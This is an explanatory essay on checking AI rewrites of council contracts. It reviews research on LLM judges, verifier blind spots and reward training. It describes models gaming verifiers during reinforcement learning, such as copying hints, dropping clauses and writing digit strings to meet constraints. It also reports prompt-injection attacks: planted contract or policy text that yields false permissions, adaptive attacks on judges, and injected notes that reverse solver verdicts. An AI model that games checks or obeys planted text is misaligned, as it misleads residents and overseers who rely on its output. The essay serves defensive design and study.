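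Keeping the contract away from the judge wouldn't solve the problem, because the judge would have nothing to compare the rewrite with, and a generator that had followed sentence 23 could still mislead the judge through the rewrite. The council has to treat the rewrite as untrusted text too.

The pipeline can restrict the judge in the same way as the generator. The judge gets no tools, and a grammar limits its verdict to "accept" or "reject". It also receives only one row at a time, so the text of sentence 23 cannot influence the verdict on sentence 31.

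Too little context makes the judge less accurate, though. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested several ways for a model to find errors in mathematical proofs. Judging each step with no surrounding text worked worse than judging it with the whole proof available. Their own method, which did better than either, rewrites the proof as blocks that each state their own premises, then checks the blocks one by one. By analogy, the row for the penalty clause should include the definition of "late" and any clause it refers to. This carries the same risk as showing the generator more of the contract. The study had no attacker, so it measures only the gain in accuracy.

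### Checking the input and the output together

Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, built a verifier that checks a user's request and a model's answer together. One agent looks for bad intent in the request and another looks for harm in the answer. They first assess the case separately, then read each other's assessments and revise their own. Finally, a third agent, the Judge, allows or blocks the answer. All three receive both texts and, in the main tests, run on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

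Detection was better when the verifier considered both the request and the answer. F1 is 1 when a verifier catches every attack without a false alarm. On prompt injection, F1 was 0.846 with only the request, 0.811 with only the answer and 0.934 with both.

In the adaptive attacks, another model rewrote 8,413 harmful requests to look educational or defensive. The attacker knew the three agents' roles but not their exact instructions. A further version also added justifications meant to sway the Judge. The table compares the attack success rates with those for a single model that reasons before giving a verdict.

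| Attack | Single model | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| Adaptive | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Adaptive, aimed at the Judge | 24.1% | 8.9% |
| Aimed at the Judge, prompt injection only | 27.6% | 10.8% |

The researchers also tested two simpler ways to combine the two analysts' verdicts. Blocking an answer if either analyst objected let through 9.6% of adaptive attacks and blocked 22.1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Blocking only if both objected let through 24.1% of attacks and blocked 4.2% of those harmless requests. The full system let through 7.3% of attacks, fewer than either rule, and blocked 6.2% of the harmless requests. It took 2.81 seconds per case, which is negligible for a council.

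The 7.3% probably underestimates how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Each adaptive request was a single rewrite (with one more try if it failed a validity check), and the attacking model didn't learn from earlier failures. A supplier could learn from theirs. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on other defences succeeded far more often.

The attack also differs, because in this study the attacker is the user, who succeeds if harmful content such as a phishing email gets through. A contract without its penalty clause contains nothing harmful for the second analyst to find. The council can check input and output together, as the study does, but it would have to tell the analysts to look for lost obligations, and nobody has measured how well that works.

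### Judges that share the generator's weaknesses

Running all three agents on one model creates another risk. If the generator dropped the penalty clause because it took it for legal padding, a judge built on the same model may make the same mistake, even without sentence 23.

Starting a new conversation doesn't make a verifier independent if it uses the same model as the generator. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on wrong answers that six models gave to questions about medical images. Each verifier judged the answers in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if their own model had produced it, even after the analysis allowed for some verifiers being lenient and some models' errors being harder to spot.

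Using a different model as the verifier helps only if that model is good enough at finding errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own proofs, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 called nearly everything correct, whichever model had written it. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis which found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The analysis also found that larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

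Adding judges helps less than it seems to. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each faulty output its own probability α of getting past a judge. If *k* related judges must all accept, the share of faulty outputs that get through is the average of αᵏ.

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of bad rewrites. If α is 0.2 for every one of them, three judges will all accept only 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that one bad rewrite in ten is a blind spot with α = 1, and that α is 1/9 for the others. A single judge still accepts 20%, but three judges will all accept

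0.1 × 1³ + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

Adding more related judges cannot bring that below 10%. The council could get below 10% by adding a check that fails in different ways from the judges, such as the code that looks for £500.

The same paper argues that a verifier's error rate must be measured on the mistakes its own generator makes, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Testing the verifier on good rewrites with random clauses deleted would therefore be misleading. It would be better to test it on rewrites that officers have had to correct.

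Officers could also audit a random sample of accepted rewrites. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds that a group of verifiers reduces blind spots much more than random audits do but takes far more work, because every verifier has to check every case. An officer who reads one contract in 20 will miss 95% of the bad rewrites that the judge accepts, but over a year might discover that the judge keeps accepting rewrites that leave out penalties.

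### What happens after a rejection

A *fail-closed* pipeline blocks the output when a check fails or doesn't run, while a *fail-open* pipeline lets it through. The right choice depends on what happens to the output next.

Barkallah and colleagues' proof checker can use a rewritten proof that has failed its check for changes in meaning. After a model rewrites a proof as blocks, another model call compares each block with the original and flags dropped arguments, stronger claims and other changes. The first model then tries again with a list of the discrepancies. It has three attempts in total, including any that a parser can't read. If the third attempt can be parsed but still has flagged blocks, the pipeline uses it anyway.

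Failing open is reasonable in the proof-grading pipeline because nobody publishes the rewritten proof. The pipeline produces a verdict on the original, and a later model, called the *calibrator*, reads the original and discards errors that the rewrite introduced. Removing the comparison step made results slightly worse and cut costs by about a quarter. Keeping the comparison but removing the calibrator's own judgement made results worse than those of a model that simply graded the original proof. The calibrator makes failing open tolerable, but the council has no equivalent. Its rewrite goes straight to residents, so it should not release a third attempt that the verifier has flagged. Each retry also gives the generator another chance to get a bad version past the verifier.

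Shim and colleagues' prompt service instead returns the user's original prompt if every edit fails its checks. This fallback is sensible because the model would have received that prompt without the service. The potential loss is also small, since the service raised average accuracy on three reasoning tests only from 63.7% to 66.0% with the smaller of two models.

Returning the original contract would at least preserve the penalty clause, although some residents wouldn't be able to understand it. The same fallback is unsafe for other tasks, such as removing personal data from a document before its release, where returning the original would publish the data.

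The original contract also still contains the planted text in sentence 23. A resident can ignore it, but a council might have an assistant that answers questions from published documents and can open case files or send email. The fallback would then deliver the planted text to the kind of component that the quarantined model was meant to protect. The supplier could bring this about just by getting the rewrite rejected, without deceiving the verifier. A pipeline should therefore return the original only to people, or to software that continues to treat it as untrusted.

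If only row 31 fails, code can restore that sentence's original wording and keep the rest of the rewrite, subject to the same precaution. If the failure affects the whole document, the council should publish nothing and send an officer both versions, the verifier's reasons and the extracted text, in which white type is visible. A timeout or an unreadable verdict from the judge should count as a rejection, because otherwise the supplier could get round the check by making the judge crash.

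Withholding a contract when its rewrite fails the check (failing closed) can also benefit the supplier, because it hides the penalty as effectively as removing the clause would. Each rejection therefore needs a named officer responsible for resolving it and a deadline.

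## Failures before and after the verified step

Even if a verifier gives the right verdict on every rewrite, residents can still read something false about the penalty. The verifier compares the rewrite with the contract, so it can't catch a falsehood already in the contract. It also can't catch errors that a model introduces when rewording the text after the check. Researchers have measured both failures in other pipelines, one that turns policy documents into access rules and one that reports a logic solver's results.

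### Faithful to the source and true

A rewrite is *faithful* if its content follows from the source document, and *true* if it matches the facts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) drew this distinction for machine-written summaries. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries it examined distorted the document or added something it didn't support. Some of the additions were true, so an unfaithful summary can still be true.

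The council has the opposite problem. Suppose sentence 23 of the contract falsely states that the penalty clause has lapsed, and the generator puts it into plain language along with the other 39 sentences. The £500 figure appears in both versions, and each version implies every sentence of the other. The rewrite is faithful to the contract, so it misleads residents about the penalty.

Some current measures leave truth out on purpose. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems in companies, has a model split each answer into claims and look for support in the documents the system retrieved. The faithfulness score is

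(supported claims + ½ × partially supported claims) / all claims.

The model's instructions define the score as grounding in the evidence, not factual correctness. If an attacker wrote the evidence, an answer that repeats the attacker's claims can score a perfect 1.

### A planted rule that passes every check

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns written access policies into rules a computer can enforce. For example, it turns the sentence "The patient's MID can not be edited" in a hospital document into a prohibition on health-care staff editing the patient's medical identification number (MID). The pipeline outputs a graph in a format standardised by NIST, the US standards agency. The graph's points are groups of users and groups of records, and the lines between them, called *edges*, include permissions and prohibitions. A computer grants a request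 if a permission covers it and no prohibition forbids it.

The pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model scores each sentence for ambiguity and rewrites the unclear ones. Another model checks that the meaning has survived, and the pipeline goes back to the original sentence if it hasn't.
2. A model decides whether the sentence describes a permission, a prohibition, an automatic response to an event, or the membership of one group in another. Several models vote on the uncertain cases.
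3. Models extract the people, actions and records involved, and the pipeline builds the graph from them.
4. A verifier checks the graph. Every sentence must be reflected in it, and every permission or prohibition must cite a source sentence. The verifier also looks for edges of the wrong type, permissions that conflict with prohibitions, events without responses, and duplicates.

On 714 sentences from four real documents, the extracted rules exactly matched human annotations 97.3% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the document. Habib and colleagues damaged the graphs in 918 controlled ways, and the verifier caught 915 of them. The verifier caught every permission the researchers had invented when it was required to cite a source sentence, but none when it wasn't.

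The verifier was much weaker against plausible mistakes, catching only 69 of 183 errors that broadened access but left a well-formed graph. In most of the misses, a permission for one field, such as the MID, had become a permission for the whole patient record, which also contains the password. A trial check that compared each permission with the wording of its source sentence flagged 114 of 120 such errors, but also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of the correct permissions.

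None of this helps if the source sentence is itself the attack. Habib and colleagues added 24 adversarial sentences to the policy of a conference-management system. Some granted access openly, some granted it indirectly, and some contained instructions to the model. The pipeline produced the permission the attacker wanted from 16 of the 24 sentences (66.7%). It produced a well-formed edge that the verifier accepts by construction from 19 (79.2%), so at least three of those edges differed from the permission the attacker wanted.

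"By construction" means that the verifier's design guarantees the result. The verifier tests the graph against the document, which now contains the planted sentence, so the new permission cites a real sentence and matches it. A model also writes some of the verifier's tests from the document's sentences, so the planted sentence can supply a test that the new permission will pass.

With only 24 sentences, the true success rate for attacks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. The result also combines the three kinds of sentence, so it doesn't show whether false rules work better than commands. But whatever the exact rate, the verifier can't detect these attacks because of what it compares.

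Habib and colleagues also loaded one of the hospital graphs into NIST's reference software and replayed 55 access requests. The software's decision matched the one implied by the graph every time. They caution that this shows the translation was faithful, not that the source was correct. If the graph had contained a planted permission, the software would have granted the attacker access just as reliably.

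### Stopping planted text before extraction

Habib and colleagues assume that people write policy documents in good faith, and place the remedies for bad faith outside the verifier. They suggest, but do not test, controls on the origin and integrity of documents, separation of instructions from data, and a classifier that screens the input for injections. Otherwise, the defence depends on an expert who sees each permission next to its source sentence.

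Separating instructions from data and screening for injections do little against a false rule written in ordinary policy language, because the rule contains no command and the extractor is supposed to turn policy statements into permissions. The expert can catch the false rule only by asking whether the role should have that access. Checking the permission against the policy sentence won't reveal the problem, because the two match.

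Control over where documents come from has had a better test. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested it alongside two other defences on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With no defence, five planted passages per question led the system to give the attacker's figure for 33 of 150 questions. Another defence was an entailment model that compared each answer with the evidence it cited. Every setup that included this model stopped attacks largely by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and accuracy on clean documents fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the entailment model never reported a contradiction, only that it couldn't confirm the answer.

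A filter that admitted only documents on an approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main configuration. But it covered only passages of text, and the system also drew on a graph whose descriptions didn't record which document they came from. When the thesis left a genuine amendment off the list, the amendment's wording still reached the model through those descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text also reached the model this way. A pipeline therefore has to track a text's origin through every summary, index or rewrite it makes.

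The council could record a *hash* of each contract when both parties sign it, which is a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Comparing hashes before the rewrite would catch a supplier who signs one version and sends another for publication. It wouldn't catch sentence 23 if that sentence was in the signed version. The council can't leave the supplier's contract off the approved list either, because that is the document it wants to publish, so an officer who knows what the parties agreed would have to spot the sentence.

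Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checking service with the same limitation. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document of rules, and the service extracts them as formal logic and reports a score for how well they represent the document. The service then checks an assistant's answers against the rules. AWS warns that the checks don't protect against prompt injection and will validate manipulated content as is. It recommends also using separate content filters. The rules also cover only what their variables record. A student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note might pass the check if no variable records whether the note is real.

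### A certified verdict in a model's words

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies what can go wrong after a correct check. Its pipeline uses a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Engineers can write a formula that describes a violation of a safety rule. Any combination that satisfies the formula is an example of the rule failing, and if there is none, the rule holds.

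The solver also produces a *certificate*, which a separate program can check without trusting the solver. But people ask questions and read answers in ordinary language, so a model turns the question into a formula, the solver decides it, and a model puts the verdict into words, a step that Huang and Deng call *narration*. The certificate covers only the solver's decision, not the translation into a formula or the narration.

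In the experiments, the formula and the verdict were always correct. The attacker controlled only some text that the narrating model read along with the verdict, either inside the formula or in a note beside it. The attacker tried to make the model report that the rule held when it failed, or the reverse. Without planted text, the only errors were 4 by Llama, out of 240 cases.

Planted text reversed the conclusion in 295 of 480 answers, or 61%. Huang and Deng then added a warning to the prompt that the formula and notes were untrusted and could not override the verdict, which cut the rate to 14%.

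| Model | Reversed, ordinary prompt | Reversed, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

Two adaptive attacks that the researchers wrote to counter the warning in the hardened prompt succeeded 43% and 22% of the time. Resistance to one kind of pressure didn't predict resistance to another. In a separate test, where a user insisted that the verdict was wrong, gpt-oss never gave in and Llama gave in 62% of the time. Yet planted text misled gpt-oss more often than any other model.

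In some of the reversed answers, the model misreported the solver's verdict and drew the conclusion that followed from the misreported verdict. Huang and Deng call these *compliant* failures. In the *stealthy* failures, the model reported the verdict correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, it reported that the solver had found no violation, then concluded that the rule failed. Stealthy failures made up 57% of the reversals with the ordinary prompt and 53% with the hardened one.

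In Huang and Deng's counts, the hardened prompt reduced compliant and stealthy failures by roughly three quarters each. This doesn't support their conclusion that the prompt mostly removes compliant failures and barely reduces stealthy ones. By the same counts, a program that checks only whether the model repeated the verdict correctly would still miss about half of the remaining reversals.

They also argue that the models weren't simply following commands, since one of the most effective planted notes, at 71%, contained none. But that note did include a polite request, so the result doesn't settle the question, though a wrong conclusion misleads the user whatever the cause.

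The exact rates probably won't carry over to a council's pipeline. All five models are open and have at most 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow the hardened prompt more reliably. But the planted texts came from fixed templates, and an attacker who kept trying new versions might do better than 43%. The answers were also limited to yes or no, whereas a contract can mislead through a slight change of emphasis.

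### When the right answer can be computed

Let *v* be the solver's verdict and ρ(v) the answer that follows from it. The function ρ has two entries: the safety rule holds if no combination satisfies the formula, and fails if one does. Huang and Deng compare three programs that could monitor the model's answer.

| What the program compares | What it misses |
|---|---|
| The verdict as the model repeated it, with *v* | Stealthy failures |
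| The model's conclusion, with the verdict as the model repeated it | Compliant failures |
| The model's conclusion, with ρ(v) | Nothing |

A stealthy failure repeats *v* correctly, so a program that reads only the repeated verdict can't distinguish it from an honest answer. A compliant failure is internally consistent, so it looks like an honest report of the opposite verdict. Only a program that compares the conclusion with ρ(v) catches both.

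Their main theorem shows that a program can catch every reversal without rejecting any right answers if and only if it can prevent every reversal. Catching them all requires computing ρ(v), and a program that can compute ρ(v) can print it in place of the model's conclusion, which is called *enforcement*. Conversely, a program that always prints the right conclusion can catch a wrong one by comparing the two. Both are possible exactly when the answer can be computed from the verdict, and enforcement then brings the reversal rate to zero, whatever the model writes.

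The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the condition helps developers see where a guarantee is possible. Huang and Deng also claim that if the condition isn't met, no defence on the output can keep the reversal rate below 100%. That is true only in the worst case, where the attacker fully controls what the model writes. The hardened prompt, which computes nothing, still kept the rate to 14% against the fixed attacks.

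The guarantee of zero has limits too. In the experiments, each model wrote an explanation followed by two fixed lines, one for the verdict and one for the conclusion. Enforcement would correct only the last line, so the explanation could still argue for the opposite answer. The guarantee also assumes that the formula represents the user's question. If planted text changes the formula, the pipeline will correctly answer a question the user didn't ask, much as Habib and colleagues' pipeline would enforce a planted rule.

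### What a rewriting pipeline can enforce

For a contract, enforcement means that code works out the published words from the contract itself, whatever the generator proposes. Code can copy a locked clause exactly, look up the supplier's registered name, or put £500 from sentence 31 into a sentence the lawyers have approved. Each of these tasks has one right output, which a program can compute.

In open prose, by contrast, a clause has many good plain-language versions, and no program can compute the right one from the contract. A verifier can only judge the version the generator wrote, and its judgement may be wrong. The council can enforce a rule such as "publish the new wording if the verifier accepts it, and the original if not", but the rule doesn't guarantee that the accepted wording is correct.

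Figures are the easiest part to enforce. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method for official statistics. Each figure has a record containing an identifier, what was measured, the place, date, value and unit. The model attaches the identifier to each number it writes. The *renderer*, the program that draws the page, looks up the record and marks the number as verified if it matches the recorded value under a stated policy. The official figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7%, so "6%" passes if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers and fails if it requires an exact match. An attacker can't forge the mark by planting a tick in the text, because the renderer ignores such symbols and marks a number only if it passes the comparison.

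Solatorio calls the method fail-closed, but an unverified number can still appear on the page without a mark. A council that wanted to block the output would have to withhold the number or the sentence. The mark also covers only the number, so £500 would still get its mark in a sentence that reverses who pays. Solatorio warns that readers may mistake the marks for a guarantee that everything is correct. The method doesn't guarantee that the records are true, so if a model fills them in from the contract, a planted figure can pass as verified.

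*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) extends this kind of check to names and types of evidence. An ordinary program chose the best credit cards for a household, and a model explained the choice as a list of claims. For each claim, the model wrote a sentence and separately declared the evidence, names and numbers behind it. Code then checked the declarations. Even without an attacker, 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed. Many of the failures were harmless, such as writing 2400.0 instead of 2400.00, and most of Sonnet's came from citing the wrong type of evidence. After the models had one chance to correct them, 28.0% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 54.3% of Sonnet's passed.

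The more serious problem is that the code reads only the declarations, so nothing checks a figure that a model mentions in a sentence but doesn't declare. Gupta acknowledges this and claims only that the declared items are correct. A stealthy failure is similar, in that the part a person reads is wrong even though the part the program reads is right.

Gupta's system publishes the claims that pass verification and drops the rest. Losing a sentence from an explanation of a household's credit cards does little harm, but a sentence dropped from a contract could be the penalty clause. For contracts, restoring the original wording is safer.

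If the generator follows an enforced clause with a sentence saying that the charge has ended, readers can be misled even though every check on the clause passes. The council could use code to print the enforced clauses in a separate box, with a notice that they take priority over the explanation. That would help careful readers, but it could confuse some of the people who most need plain language.

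The council can avoid the narration step by checking the finished page and publishing it unchanged. Code would record a hash of the version the verifier accepted and refuse to publish any other. No model could then reword the text between the check and publication.

If the council translates the accepted page into Polish, a second system writes new text that the verifier has never checked. Code can still ensure that the Polish version keeps the £500 and the supplier's name, but the wording about who pays whom needs its own check against the signed contract. The same applies to an audio summary of the page, or to a chatbot's answers to residents' questions about it.

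## What happens when the verifier is the training reward

So far, the council's verifier has only accepted or rejected rewrites, so the generator has had no chance to adapt to it. But the verifier can score large numbers of rewrites, and the council's vendor could use those scores as the learned reward to train the generator with reinforcement learning.

Developers already train models this way for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. They call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Nobody has to mark the outputs, and a program gives the same output the same score every time. But the verifier's mistakes also shape what the generator learns.

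### How accepted errors spread

For a single rewrite, let *c* be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *R* be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

R = c + e,

where *e* is the verifier's error: 1 for accepting a faulty rewrite, −1 for rejecting a correct one, and 0 otherwise. Training uses only R. A complete rewrite and an accepted rewrite without the penalty clause both earn 1, so training makes both more likely.

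Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the error term takes over. They assume that the verifier never rejects correct work, so every accepted output is either correct or an accepted error. If *g* is the probability of a correct output and *h* the probability of an accepted error, the average reward is

p = g + h.

Training raises p, but p can rise while g falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of rewrites early in training, and a quarter of those lack a clause. Later it accepts 90%, and 40% of those lack a clause. The reward has risen by 10 points, but the share of correct rewrites has fallen from 60% to 54%. In general, if *q* is the share of errors among accepted outputs, correctness falls whenever

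p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises).

The share q can rise because the generator produces its own training examples. If it already produces more errors that pass the verifier than correct rewrites, training reinforces those errors more often.

In a small example from the paper's appendix, the generator can write only three versions of a contract. It writes a complete version with 30% probability, a faulty one that drops the penalty clause but passes the verifier with 40%, and one that fails with 30%. The first small step of training makes both passing versions more likely, but the faulty one gains almost two points for every point the complete one gains. If the probabilities were 35%, 60% and 5%, there would be few failures left to replace, and the faulty version would gain partly at the expense of the complete one, which would lose about 3 points for every 10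 the faulty one gained.

For a real model, the outcome also depends on how the three kinds of output share the model's weights. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights would move to make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The term containing q is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The other term is positive when the errors have even more of whatever distinguishes correct outputs from rejected ones. For example, if the verifier rejects long rewrites, training favours short ones, and a rewrite that drops clauses is shorter than a correct one. When this term is negative, it can stop the share of errors from growing. In the three-version example it is −1 and the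 term containing q is 2q, so the share of errors grows only when it is already above half.

In a simulation of this, a simple model chose from a fixed list of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start of training, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A verifier that wrongly accepts a few kinds of response can therefore still be a useful reward if the generator rarely produces them when training starts, although the threshold depends on the model and the task.

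### A verifier that checks two digits

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberately weak verifier. The model received six digits and a table matching each digit to a pair of digits. The model had to replace each digit with its pair, so the correct answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint that was right in the last pair and wrong somewhere before it, so copying the hint always earned the full reward.

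The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of RLVR, with 320 responses in total. They repeated this with five random seeds and got the following average results on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
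| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The model had nearly stopped doing the task, but a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought that training had gone almost perfectly.

The researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before RLVR, so this experiment shows that RLVR can amplify an existing error but not that it will introduce one. Moya and colleagues cite other work in which models learned a shortcut during RLVR. The models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but they often listed each example's label instead. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only the labels.

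A contract can contain the equivalent of the hint without anyone planting it. Many contracts end with a schedule of charges. If the verifier only checks that every sum of money in the contract appears in the rewrite, a generator can pass by copying the schedule and skipping the clauses that explain who pays and when. Training on thousands of such contracts would consistently reward that shortcut.

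A supplier who knew this could write the schedule to exploit it. The decoy figure described earlier, a second £500 in a harmless sentence, hides the loss of the penalty clause only if the generator happens to drop that clause. A generator trained on the weak check may have learned to drop clauses whenever their figures appear elsewhere. The supplier would then need no instruction like the one in sentence 23, and a filter that looks for commands would find nothing. This is an extrapolation, because Moya and colleagues tested neither documents nor attackers, but it relies on the same gap between what the verifier checks and what the task requires.

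### What audits add

More data from the same verifier can't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same verifier, model and random choices. In one case every accepted output is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training produces the same outputs, scores and weight changes in both, so no program that relies on that record alone can distinguish them. No such program can be guaranteed to reduce the errors without also reducing correct outputs.

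This result applies only to methods with no other knowledge of the task. An officer who reads an accepted rewrite and knows that it should contain a penalty clause has the knowledge missing from the record. In the paper, an *audit* is a true label for one accepted response, like the one this officer could give.

The researchers used the audits to correct each training step. They estimated the weight change that would make the audited errors less likely, then removed any part of it that would alter the acceptance rate. If acceptance keeps rising at the same speed while errors become rarer, correct outputs must become more common. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

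Most of the benefit came from the labels. Under full auditing, a simpler correction that skipped the adjustment for acceptance ended with 98.4% of test answers correct, compared with 97.2% with the adjustment. The adjustment mainly helped the model improve sooner.

Labelling would take a council more work than the experiment's 72 labels did, because reading a contract takes longer than comparing 12 digits and a real generator would need many more training examples. The labels in the experiment were also always right. If an officer regularly overlooks softened wording, such as "may have to pay" instead of "must pay", the corrected training will still favour it.

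### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

The digit task was built to be gamed, but the same pattern appears in ordinary training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as the number of words or sentences. The verifier checks only the constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality when it answered one request without constraints. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than five digits. This response passed the check, but its quality score was 2.

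The researchers then trained three small open models in five configurations, using about 95,000 prompts. With the verifier's score as the reward, the models met the constraints of 44.9% of test prompts on average, up from 27.0% before training. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of the answers' quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Quality fell most, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the original model had failed the constraints and the trained one met them. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed, so training made the answers worse even where the original model had already passed the verifier.

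Yoon and colleagues explain what the reward leaves out with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a response *y*,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The verifier stands in for the first factor, the chance that the response meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second factor, how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone, so it does not penalise a string of five digits for being a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

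One possible fix is to add a bonus for that likelihood, measured as the average log-probability that the original model assigns to the response's tokens. Models exploited this bonus too. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive answers, because repetition is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with the verifier reward alone.

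The researchers' own method, CALIF, rewards a middle range of likelihood instead of the highest. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these answers, both computed from the request alone, set a lower limit ℓ₀ and an upper limit ℓ₁. For a new response with likelihood ℓ, the reward is usually:

- the verifier's score, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
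- the verifier's score plus a bonus of 0.1, if ℓ is between the limits and the response meets at least one constraint
- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

With CALIF, the models met the constraints of 34.6% of prompts on average, up from 27.0%, and quality was 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. CALIF therefore gave up more than half of the gain in compliance to keep the answers useful. Holding the model closer to its original behaviour, a common safeguard, gave a worse trade-off between compliance and quality. On Qwen3-1.7B, a setting strong enough to preserve quality raised compliance only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8%.

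Yoon and colleagues also tried a language model's quality rating as the bonus. Three of the four models trained this way scored higher for quality than the matching CALIF model. But the judges used in training had the same instructions as the final evaluation, so that score favours the models trained with them. On three other benchmarks with more detailed marking criteria, CALIF did better on most measures.

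CALIF probably wouldn't protect the penalty clause from being dropped. It averages likelihood over the tokens in the response, and a missing sentence contributes none. A fluent contract with 39 sentences could easily fall within the same limits as one with 40. The method is better suited to catching a generator that meets a sentence-length limit by writing fragments, since fragments would look unlikely in a plain-language contract.

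### When the verifier is nearly exact

The best case for using a verifier as the training reward comes from software whose correctness a program can prove. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some inputs.

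In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both code and the hints that the verifier needs to prove it correct. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote acceptable programs for 66.1% of the held-out tasks before training and 93.5% afterwards. Training it to imitate reference solutions instead lowered the figure to 53.2%. Those solutions show finished proofs, but the verifier can also give feedback on the model's own failed attempts.

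Much of the gain came from partial credit. A proof consists of many smaller claims, called *obligations*, and the verifier reports which ones it couldn't prove. Ma and colleagues rewarded the weighted share of obligations that the program met. The same model reached 71.0% when they trained it with only a pass-or-fail reward. If every attempt at a hard task fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

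A council could also give partial credit, using a table that pairs each of the 40 original sentences with its replacement. A verifier could then reward the share of rows that pass. But one failed row would barely lower the score, even if that row contained the penalty clause. The Dafny reward avoids this by adding a large bonus for a complete proof, so no partial proof can outscore a complete one.

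A model can still pass an exact verifier by changing what it has to prove. It can weaken the specification, or add a statement that the verifier accepts as an assumption. Ma and colleagues point out that in either case the verifier certifies a program no engineer would accept, so they run a separate audit on every submission.

The audit is an automatic program, unlike the true labels in the digit experiment. It recovers the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the original. It also looks for assumptions that the model has added in place of proof. The audit overrides the verifier in the score:

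| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that passes after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The comparison with pass-or-fail training doesn't measure the audit's value, because both rewards gave no credit for unsound proofs. The audit is also part of the reward, so training would reinforce any trick it missed. The audit's exact comparison leaves little room for such tricks, but its search for added assumptions is more vulnerable because it depends on the developers knowing every construct that the verifier accepts without proof.

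Ma and colleagues also had the model fix bugs in real software, and graded each fix with tests the model couldn't see. In a run where a second model helped complete the proofs, the share of held-out bugs it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the verifier. Without that help, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend during training.

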